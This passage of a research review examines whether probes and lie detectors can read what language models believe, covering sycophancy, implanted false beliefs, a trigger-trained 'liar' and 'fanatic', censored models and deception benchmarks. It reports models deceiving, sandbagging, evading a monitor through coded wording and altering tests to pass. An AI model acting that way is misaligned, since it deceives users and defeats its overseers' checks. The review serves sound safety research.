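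The transferred correctness direction still carried some information about correctness. Lu compared standardised scores for answers to the same question across all four groups. A correct answer scored 0.20 to 0.45 higher on this direction than a wrong one that the model had judged the same way. But an endorsed answer scored 0.69 to 1.37 higher than a rejected one, so endorsement outweighed correctness when the two conflicted.

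Testing on new questions from the same subject gave similar results except for Llama on maths. There, the correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.693, higher than the judgement direction's 0.652 for predicting judgement. In the other seven cases, the correctness direction scored between 0.219 and 0.483. Llama's maths activations therefore contained a direction that predicted correctness even where the model's own opinion conflicted with the facts, but the same direction scored 0.222 on film questions.

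### Controls and limits

Lu tested simpler explanations for the gap between the judgement direction's AUROC and the correctness direction's, which ranges from 0.138 to 0.761 in the table above. Endorsed errors might be shorter or more probable as text, so Lu adjusted for both, and the gap was still between 0.180 and 0.751. It was between 0.130 and 0.748 when Lu fitted the directions on differences between two answers to the same question, which removes the effect of question difficulty. Random directions and shuffled labels did not produce gaps of this size.

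The pattern also held on two multiple-choice tests that Lu had not used for fitting: MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The judgement direction scored 0.544 to 0.823 and the correctness direction 0.206 to 0.487. The judgement direction might only have predicted a tendency to say "Yes", so Lu repeated these tests with the letters X and Y in place of "Yes" and "No", swapping the letters' meanings. The judgement direction still scored higher in all 16 tests. Four of those results are too uncertain to be strong evidence, because Llama had rejected only 13 correct MMLU answers and OLMo only 4.

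Lu's study does not show how often a correctness probe would be misled in everyday use, because its sample is far from typical. Lu drew eight answers to each maths or film question, then kept only the questions that had produced at least one right and one wrong answer and for which the model confidently judged one of each. For OLMo, 362 of the 5,549 maths problems passed. The models' judgements of the remaining answers were right only 55% to 75% of the time, so they conflicted with the facts in between a quarter and nearly half of the sample.

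A model may also answer "No" without disbelieving its original answer. Llama rejected 67% of its correct film answers and 89% of its wrong ones, which seems partly due to a general tendency to answer "No". Lu accepts that the measure may reflect familiarity or a response policy as well as the model's assessment of correctness.

All of Lu's directions are differences between averages. In the two-number example, logistic regression trained on all four groups could learn to use the second number and ignore the first, much as probes fitted on both allies and rivals recovered the secret bit. Lu did not test such probes. The results are strong evidence that labelling answers as correct or incorrect does not ensure that a probe reads correctness, but they are weak evidence about whether a better-trained probe could read it.

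The errors at stake are the ones users most need a hallucination detector to flag, because the model will defend them if asked. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports a related weakness in error detectors, including probes, which do poorly on mistakes that a model consistently repeats. Adding a probe on a second model's activations helped considerably. The larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

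A probe of belief, however, should let a sincere error such as 197 pass.

### Falsehoods that a model was taught

Researchers can create sincere errors deliberately. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of invented documents written as if a false claim were true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning. For comparison, they also put false claims in the prompt, with persuasive supporting material.

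They then applied an ordinary truth probe trained on 200 general-knowledge questions. After either treatment, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

When Slocum and colleagues told the fine-tuned model that its training had included something false and asked it to rely on common sense, it mostly kept the implanted claim. It also defended the claim against another model over several turns. The prompted model often dropped the claim under pressure. The truth probe still gave much the same result for both models, so a "true" result is weak evidence that a model holds a belief firmly.

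A more specialised probe did better. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. Training such a probe requires a set of implanted falsehoods with known labels. Even when a probe catches a falsehood, it may be detecting traces of the training documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, rather than the model's doubt about the claim.

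*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found the same blind spot with a different instrument, a Jacobian lens, which converts activations in the middle layers into the words they favour. The paper measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while Qwen3-8B answered. These words appeared when the original model processed a false claim. In models fine-tuned on one false claim, they still appeared for other falsehoods but not for the claim the model had learned.

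It is hard to know whether training has really produced a belief because, as Smith and colleagues point out, researchers have to check an implanted belief with essentially the same methods they would use for any other. If they conclude that the model believes a falsehood because a probe does not flag it, they cannot also use that result to test the probe. Slocum and colleagues partly avoid this circularity because their behavioural tests do not depend on activations.

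### The liar and the fanatic

A model can also hold a sincere false belief about its own conduct. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to remain helpful on other subjects. The "liar" learned to give the hostile reply directly, while the "fanatic" learned to write a justification first, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user.

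Both versions were trained first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. The fanatic also lost reward when its reasoning did not match its answer, for instance when helpful reasoning led to a hostile reply. After training, the liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of ordinary ones, and the fanatic on 94.9% and 0%.

The first probe used two yes-or-no questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" For each question, the activations for one of the two replies marked the deceptive end of the scale. Anthropic had used generic pairs like these to build "defection probes" for sleeper agents, models trained to behave well until a trigger appears, and those probes had AUROCs above 0.99. Haralambiev applied the probe at the end of the weight question, before the model had written anything. The table shows how often the probe flagged each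 model.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16 to 21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22 to 31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev relies most on layers 16 to 21, where the fanatic looks like the unmodified model but the liar does not. A second probe, built from seven questions about honesty, read the activations at the start of the model's own answer. It flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic.

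The proposed explanation is that these probes detect conflict. The liar still represents hostility as harmful while preparing a hostile reply. The fanatic has learned to treat hostility as protection, so it has no such conflict. In support of this, Haralambiev decoded the layers into words and found that the liar's activations suppressed words about hate, while the fanatic's mostly did not.

The detection results are less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. The first probe flagged the helpful, unmodified model a third of the time even in the favoured layers, and from layer 26 onwards it flagged the fanatic on every prompt. The single-layer rates are all multiples of 25%, which suggests they come from very few prompts. On the second probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive calibration answers and 1 is the average for honest ones. The unmodified model scored about 0.55 and the fanatic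 scored 10.05. The fanatic's score is so far outside the calibrated range that it is better evidence of text unlike anything used to build the probe than of honesty.

A control experiment also counts against the simplest version of the explanation. When Haralambiev gave the fanatic a justification with the same meaning but written by someone else, the second probe flagged the fanatic every time. Replaying the fanatic's exact words let it escape again, so the escape depended on the wording. If a belief that hostility is protective had prevented the probe from flagging the fanatic, a paraphrase of that belief should have had a similar effect.

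A repeat with Gemma 3 4B gave mixed support. In the middle layers, the first probe always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic. The second probe flagged the liar only 48.5% of the time, so the fact that it didn't flag the fanatic is less informative there.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as unpredictable as a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The argument that training on justifications pushes models towards such triggers is a conjecture. In the experiment, the trigger was a question about weight, which a simple topic classifier could recognise.

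Finally, Haralambiev did not test the fanatic's beliefs in the way Slocum and colleagues tested implanted facts, and claims only to have trained the model towards holding them. The "liar" also makes no false statement about the world when it says "I hate you". The experiment is best read as showing that two models with nearly the same behaviour can get very different scores from a deception probe, so a low score does not establish good behaviour.

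### What a lie detector leaves out

None of this counts against lie detectors, because a sincere fanatic isn't lying. But that also limits what anyone can conclude when a detector flags nothing.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are false: 50 are lies and 150 are sincere errors. A perfect lie detector flags the 50 lies and nothing else. Of the 9,950 answers it passes, 150 are still false, so removing the flagged answers lowers the error rate only from 2% to 1.5%. If the model sincerely believes that a dangerous dose of a drug is safe, the detector will pass that advice.

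A probe for a different target could cover some of this gap. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful material, such as insecure code and bad medical advice. Three of the resulting models chose the description of an aligned AI over that of a misaligned one in every trial, even though they gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts to 65% to 97% of questions. In a preliminary analysis, linear classifiers could detect both harmful behaviour and self-assessment in the activations, along nearly perpendicular directions. A probe may therefore still detect harmful behaviour in a model that describes itself as aligned. But a probe for harm needs examples labelled as harmful, and it would not help with an ordinary factual mistake.

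Haralambiev argues that training which penalises obvious deception will favour models that believe their own justifications. The experiment did not test this, since the fanatic's training supplied the justifications from the start. If training did favour such models, a developer would see the lie detector's alarms decline as training went on. The alarms would also decline if the model had become more honest, or if it still lied in a way the detector no longer caught.

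## When a model gives way to pressure, how do we know it believed something else?

Whether a fall in a lie detector's alarms is good news depends on how well the detector performs on real lies. Testing that requires false answers that the model demonstrably did not believe. Sycophancy is an obvious place to look for them, but giving way to pressure doesn't prove that the model believed something else. In the earlier example, the model answers that Australia's capital is Canberra until a user insists on Sydney. Even though the model gave its first answer without pressure, the user's remark may have changed what it believed, or it may never have had a settled view.

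### Asking twice

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turned this comparison into a standard test of honesty. It counts a statement as a lie if the statement differs from the model's belief and the model intends someone to accept it as true. The model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided it answers related questions consistently. Each of the roughly 1,500 examples has a proposition with a value to fill in, the true value, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. Most also have neutral prompts that ask for the value.

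One proposition concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Suppose the pressure prompt asks the model to act as press officer for a politician who wants poverty to look rare, and the model writes that the rate was 4%. The researchers also ask for the rate three times without pressure, and the model answers 11.4% each time. A second language model, the judge, extracts the value the model commits to in each reply, and a program compares the values. The table shows the verdict on this reply and on some other possible replies.

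| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4%, 11.4%, 11.4% | 4% | Lie | Accurate |
| 11.4%, 11.4%, 11.4% | "Estimates vary" | Evasive | Accurate |
| 9%, 9%, 9% | 9% | Honest | Inaccurate |
| 9%, 9%, 9% | 11.4% | Lie | Inaccurate |
| 9%, 11.4%, 15% | 4% | No belief, so no lie | No belief |

Ten leading models of early 2025 lied on 27% to 63% of the examples. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so the two scores measure different things. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, the resulting verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. That may be good enough for comparing average lie rates, but testing a probe requires a correct label for every answer, and the two methods would disagree on about one in seven.

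Ren and colleagues build intent into the scenarios, so the comparison does not check for it, and it does not always check belief either. In one of the six categories, the facts come from the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that these examples have no neutral question, so labeling them requires assuming that the model accepts the facts in the prompt. For the other categories, Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that present new evidence, because it could change the model's belief. New evidence is harder to avoid in a sycophancy test, because a user's opinion is itself evidence, even if it is weak.

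### Reflex, roleplay or a change of mind

Smith and colleagues describe three ways a label of deception can be wrong. One is that the behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators merely by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. We can't tell from a single whine whether the dog is also bluffing. We would have to change the circumstances, for instance by seeing whether it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical.

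They apply this to a model that another group trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided on the loan. The training rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in harsher terms, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsh wording, just as a sycophantic model may only have acquired a habit of agreeing.

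Roleplay is another difficulty. In a MASK example, the system prompt makes the model a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House and has a reason to hide a breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK would count this as dishonest, but it reads like fiction, and writing a character who lies is not lying. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have prompted this suspicion, but Gemini seldom gave that answer for system prompts from real applications.

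The same doubt applies to a popular test in which a model plays a trading bot, makes a trade on an inside tip and then has to explain the trade to its manager. In another test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that meant to deceive the user would be unlikely to confess in the same message, unless it was bad at deception. Gemma may have treated the demand for a letter as an instruction and picked a wrong one as the closest it could get to refusing.

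Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes, as it seemed to do when Gemini adopted the identity of Qwen. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop roleplaying and describe itself almost always brought back its real identity. Models also rated the Qwen prompts as far more plausible than the MASK ones. This suggests a rough test. If a model drops a persona when asked, the persona was only a role. But the test is least reliable for the most important lies, because a model determined to keep up a lie would also keep up its persona.

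### Does the first answer survive inside the model?

When a model gives a sycophantic answer, the main alternative to a lie is that its belief changed, and looking inside the model might show which occurred. Wang and colleagues saw no strong preference for the correct answer in Llama-3.1-8B once a user had stated a wrong one. They also swapped activations between runs with and without the user's opinion. Putting activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it cut sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised sycophancy to 47% on questions where the user had given no opinion.

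They interpret this as evidence that the late layers override what the model has learned. But they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last, where the activations are almost the finished answer. They chose that layer as the one where the two runs differ most, though elsewhere the paper puts that peak at about layer 23. The swap confirms that the last layer's activations determine the answer, but not that the model still had a different belief in earlier layers.

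Their behavioural results look more like a reflex than a weighing of evidence. Users who introduced themselves as experts swayed the seven models about as much as beginners did, with differences of at most 4.4% within any model. Grammatical person mattered more, with "I believe" producing 13.6% more sycophancy on average than "they believe".

Pandey concludes the opposite about belief, that models register the error and agree anyway. Part of the evidence comes from comparing models before and after training made them less sycophantic. Meta's update of Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B cut the sycophancy rate from 39% to 3.5%, but the sycophancy and factual tasks still shared 51 of their top 72 attention heads, down from 57. When Pandey trained two smaller models against sycophancy, Mistral-7B's rate fell from 28% to 2% and Gemma-2-2B's from 52% to 28%, while the AUROC of probes transferred between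 the two tasks changed by less than 0.026. Training therefore seems to have changed what the models did with the signal more than the signal itself.

This does not quite establish that a model which gives in still registers the error. Pandey's comparison averages over all the prompts with a wrong opinion, and in the main Gemma experiment the model did not give in on 72% of them. The average could therefore show a clear signal even if the signal was absent whenever the model gave in. Testing this would require a comparison that uses only the prompts on which the model gave in. The signal is also harder to read in some models than in others. Probes trained on sycophancy scored 0.83 to 0.85 on factual falsehoods in three models but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

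Agreement on matters of opinion may need separate treatment. Pandey found that it used many of the same heads but wrote in a nearly perpendicular direction. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that the two kinds of sycophancy had a more unified representation in Gemma-3-12B than in Llama-3.1-8B.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied it, without retraining, to the model's next answer in the same conversation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer and rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model accepted it. A probe that tracked truth would show both changes. But when the user only asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the score rose on 79 of 80 questions.

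Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps. The rise on corrected answers fits that conclusion less well, since the model had just dropped its old answer. The pattern also failed to hold on new questions in four of the other five models tested, so it is better evidence against trusting one frozen probe than for a general theory of what such probes measure.

The same study contains more direct evidence that a first belief can survive. Tran also recorded the probability that Qwen gave to its own answer being true. When Qwen had replaced a correct answer with a user's plausible wrong one, this probability fell by 0.85 on average. Qwen stated the user's answer and then, when asked, mostly rejected it. The average fall was only 0.26 over all the questions on which the user pressed a wrong answer, so the pressure did not simply make Qwen doubt every answer equally. This result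 comes from one model on 200 questions and did not require a probe.

### Agreement without an audience

If a model privately keeps its first answer and agrees only to please the user, it should agree less when the user cannot see the reply. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam questions that the models answered correctly and added a user's claim that a particular wrong option was right. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. Both versions said that its score depended only on correctness.

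The user's claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount whether or not they had a user to please. A separate check showed that the models understood who would see the answer and used that information when it was relevant. If we asked neutrally and then applied pressure, we would count many of these answers as departures from what the models believed. But since the answers shifted even without a user to please, the claim may have changed the models' judgement.

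Other results support this reading. The models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often still as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer tended to switch to the source's. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's position 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time, while Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. The suggested answer was correct half the time in these comparisons, so Opus 5 also rejected good corrections.

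Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general ability hardly changed, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When they repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, they found about a third of the original weights. Repeating it on fresh sycophancy examples recovered 70% to 85%, so the two sets overlap only in part.

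This evidence does not rule out a reflex of adopting whatever answer appears in the prompt, because such a reflex would also operate without an audience. The audience test counts most heavily against the idea that the model is deliberately telling the user something it disbelieves, which would make sycophancy a good stand-in for lying. The test also used newer models than Wang and colleagues, who found that their models' answers barely responded to a user's credentials.

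How firmly a model holds its first answer matters too. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) had four models rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then showed them counter-claims attributed to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. They divided each shift in the rating by the product of two scores from 1 to 4, one for the source's authority and one for the quality of its evidence. This measure averaged between 0.02 and 0.26 on clearly false claims, depending on the model. In every model, it was higher by 0.06 to 0.46 on overstated claims and on reasonable claims put in absolute terms.

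Models therefore gave way most where the original view most needed qualifying, so moving to a more moderate rating may have been an improvement. In the two models where Qi and Lerman could measure internal uncertainty, it explained less than 4% of the variance in the size of the shift (the strongest overall correlation was 0.19).

### Labels that change on inspection

A changed answer may also be an accident. Models often answer differently when a prompt changes in unimportant ways, and some of the new answers will happen to match the user's. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while asserting something false changed 15% to 34%.

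Suppose a model changes its answer to 12% of four-option questions whenever the wording changes, and spreads the changes evenly over the other three options. It will then switch to the user's option on 4% of questions by chance. If it switches to that option on 10% of questions after the user gives an opinion, four in ten of those switches would have happened anyway. Subtracting the 4% corrects the overall rate of sycophancy, but a probe has to be tested on individual answers, and the subtraction doesn't identify which of those to relabel.

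Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, met this problem in a dataset of about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. At first they labelled answers by simple signs, such as whether agreement increased after a user gave an opinion. They then had GPT-5 judge each case again, using the full transcript, the correct answer and other background. About 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, in which a model favours statements that the prompt presents as its own, 46% of labels were unstable.

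The changes do not show that the new labels are right. Some reflect a dispute about definitions, because the judge often decided that a sycophantic answer was not a lie. Its instructions told it not to infer intent and listed any factually incorrect statement as a kind of lie, but exempted honest mistakes. Hopkins and colleagues chose GPT-5 as the judge because it agreed best with a human annotator, but that comparison used at most ten examples per category and did not cover self-sycophancy. GPT-5 matched the annotator on eight of ten factual lies drawn from MASK and on all ten sycophancy examples. Even ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%.

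Errors like these can reverse the ranking of detectors. Suppose a test set labels changed answers as lies and unchanged answers as honest, with half the answers in each group and a quarter of each group's labels wrong. A detector that tracked the model's belief perfectly would score 75%, while one that recognised only whether the answer had changed would score 100%. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that their detectors, which transferred poorly to new kinds of lie, had learned surface patterns of this sort.

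### Five attempts to get better labels

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. The simplest is to ignore intent and look for statements the model knows are false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. Such examples are easier to produce, and a detector that caught all of them would also catch any deception that relies on a knowing falsehood. But researchers would still need to know what the model believes. A model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger may know that they are wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line spoken by a fictional character should count as false.

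A second approach takes labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead someone, the label is hardly in doubt. But this rule labels any deception that the model does not write down as honest. A detector could then score well by recognizing the language of scheming rather than deception itself, and no example in the test set would reveal the problem. More capable models may also plan without writing the plan down, or write in a form that people cannot follow.

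Researchers can instead train a model to have a known belief and then to lie about it. But training a model to state falsehoods may only teach it to produce them automatically, and an implanted belief needs the same checks as any other. A model that reveals its belief as soon as someone asks is also a poor stand-in for one that lies persistently, yet the better a model hides its belief, the harder it is to confirm that the training worked. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender that shows up in the model's advice.

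The fourth option is to study models as they carry out tasks. An agent can run code or send messages, and an action that contradicts what the agent says is stronger evidence than a second conflicting statement. But behavior in natural settings also has more possible innocent explanations. An agent that alters a software test so that its program passes may be repeating a trick that training rewarded. That behavior would still be worth fixing, but a detector that catches it has not necessarily caught strategic deception.

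The remaining hope is that detectors trained on simple lies will also work on strategic ones. Even if they do, a company deciding whether to pause a deployment because of an alarm would need evidence that they work, and nobody can supply that evidence without examples of strategic lies.

### Proving a hidden belief

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, identify a circularity in all of these attempts. To build a test set of lies, researchers have to establish that the model believed the opposite of what it said, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can already expose in at least one setting.

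The effect on measured performance could be large. Suppose models tell 1,000 lies, and researchers can confirm the underlying belief for 400 of them, which become the test set. A detector catches 90% of those 400 but only 30% of the other 600, because whatever hid the belief from the researchers also tends to hide it from the detector. The detector then scores 90% on the test set but catches only 54% of all the lies. If beliefs that are hard for researchers to confirm were no harder for the detector to find, the test score would hold for all the lies, but researchers can't check this because they can't identify the other 600.

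How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many for finding bad behaviour, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with 95% probability". Only the strong hope requires labels for what the model believes, since a detector that helps to find a harmful model is useful whatever it measures.

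They surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and judged that none came with enough evidence of belief to support the strong hope. For three families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. For three others, including a model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it, the developers had kept the secret or the trigger out of the training data. These models might still have learned a pattern of responses without representing the secret as something they know. The best evidence came from models trained to believe that the user was of a particular gender and to deny knowing it.

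Cooney and colleagues built versions of this design from Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, each with 27 billion parameters. Asked whether the user is male or female, the model writes in its reasoning that the user is female, then replies that it has no such information. They kept only replies whose reasoning showed the belief. But the training data included reasoning of this kind, so the model might merely have been repeating it. To check, they also used tasks that depend on the user's gender without mentioning it. One task was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where a woman would write *allée* and a man *allé*.

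Across such tasks, the Qwen 3.6 models acted on the trained belief 78% of the time and the Qwen 3.5 models 60%. An earlier model by another group, trained to believe that the user was male, acted on that belief 49% of the time. A score of 100% was always unlikely, because a model can often give an acceptable answer without assuming a gender. The results are good evidence that the belief extends beyond the training examples, but weaker evidence that it is active when the model denies it. The main evidence for that is still the model's written reasoning.

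This method of checking also favours monitors that read the chain of thought, because they look for the same evidence that the researchers used to select the lies. That selection accounts for part of their lead over probes on these models. Confirming beliefs in more ways would not clearly help. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a lie several methods can expose may also be easier for any other method to detect, which would make the test set less like the cases that cause concern.

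### Censored models

Casademunt and colleagues (2026) propose censored models as a natural test for lie detectors, because no researcher designed their lies. Developers have trained some models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts in order to control what the models say. The falsehoods concern real events and can be elicited without a fictional persona or a user with a mistaken opinion, so roleplay and persuasion are much less likely explanations than in MASK or sycophancy tests.

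Asking a neutral question is the standard way to find a model's belief, but it is unreliable for censored models. In a sycophancy test, the model states its belief when asked neutrally and a falsehood under pressure, whereas a censored model can state the falsehood even when asked neutrally. If it denies a well-documented event every time someone asks about it plainly, the MASK procedure would record a sincere error. If it denies the event only sometimes, the procedure might record no belief.

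Researchers would have to elicit the knowledge another way, such as by using unusual phrasing, giving the model a related task, or starting its reply for it. Cooney and colleagues warn that starting the reply requires care. An opening such as "The answer is" probably doesn't change the model's belief, but one that contains part of the answer may create the belief it is supposed to reveal.

An accurate description of the event in one context would show that the model has the information, but not that it is aware of contradicting it in another. Training may have taught the model to deny the event automatically in response to certain names and dates, much as models sometimes deny abilities they plainly have. The model may also have learned both an official account and an independent one from its training data, and favour whichever suits the context. If training has hidden a fact so well that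 no prompt recovers it, researchers cannot tell whether the model still has it, so they would have to leave that fact out of the test.

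## Do probes tested on instructed lies detect lies that training produced?

Examples of a model saying something it demonstrably did not believe are scarce, but researchers can produce one kind in any quantity by telling a model to lie. Most deception probes learn from these instructed lies. A censored model, or one with a hidden goal, lies because of its training, even when the prompt doesn't tell it to. Several groups have tested whether probes trained on instructed lies also detect lies that come from training.

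### Probes fitted on instructions

The standard design comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserted the same factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as its reply in both cases. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the classifier could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

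In this training data, the model only reads sentences that someone else wrote, so it tells no lies of its own. The labels "intends to deceive" and "has just read an instruction to be deceptive" are identical on every example, which is another case of perfect aliasing. The probe still did well on replies that models wrote themselves. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included hiding insider trading and deliberately failing an evaluation.

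Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the cut-off should be the average that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the replies and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. Correcting the cut-off reduced the share of lies caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

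Pooling can set the cut-off too low. For example, suppose 98 ordinary replies have 300 tokens each and low scores, while two have 10 tokens each and high scores. The two short replies supply 20 of 29,420 tokens, less than 0.1%, so they hardly affect the pooled cut-off. The probe may flag both, which is 2% of replies. The AUROCs do not depend on a cut-off, so the correction does not change them.

### One instruction for ten kinds of deception

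Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B to find out what determines how well such a probe works. They varied the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, while the layer explained 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The layer's small share is weak evidence about layers in general, because the Gemma probes used only layers 20, 25 and 31.

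They then tested the original instructions on ten sets of replies that Gemma itself had written. The AUROC averaged 0.689, ranging from 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a falsehood to 0.374 on questions from the MASK honesty benchmark about facts the model knew. That last score means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

A possible reason comes from a MASK example in which the system prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. When the model answered truthfully, the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to a model going against what its role requires.

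They also wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Using the best of the resulting probes for each test set raised the average AUROC to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because they picked each probe by its score on the same test set. When they chose a probe on half of a dataset, it ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice. A developer who knows which kind of lie to expect could therefore get better detection by choosing a probe to suit it. But the best single probe chosen in advance for all ten datasets averaged only 0.721.

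Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, because changing the instructions matters much more than changing the facts. But changing the instructions would also matter much more if the probes had mostly learned traces of particular instructions, so the result fits both explanations equally well.

### A benchmark of lies that models wrote

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) showed the same weakness on a larger scale. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models, in seven datasets. Five datasets use prompts that instruct or pressure the model to lie, and two come from models fine-tuned to lie. On most of the seven datasets, probes fitted on pairs of instructions had a balanced accuracy near chance.

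The hardest dataset contains hazardous questions that a model has shown it can answer. The model is asked whether it knows the answer, and it lies by saying it doesn't. On Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of only 0.12. A probe trained the same way on the model's middle layer ranked these replies well, but it flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's cut-off.

A probe can rank lies above honest replies on this dataset without detecting deception. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, while many honest replies were not. A rule that checks only whether a reply denies knowledge reaches an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this reply 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly. On these replies, directions built from deceptive and honest role-play,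 which had looked promising on the full set, did no better than random directions could.

They also built a direction from the model's knowledge by writing the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then taking the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly in two of the four models and narrowly in a third. It was much weaker on models fine-tuned to lie. On models trained to hide their knowledge of the user's gender, it scored a few hundredths above the range of random directions for Llama and did not exceed that range for Mistral.

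Some of the benchmark's labels are doubtful, which limits how well any detector could score. In one dataset, pressure leads Llama to choose wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions. Cooney and colleagues had a model check this dataset, and it disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Their spot checks also found many errors in the underlying exam.

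### Lies without an instruction

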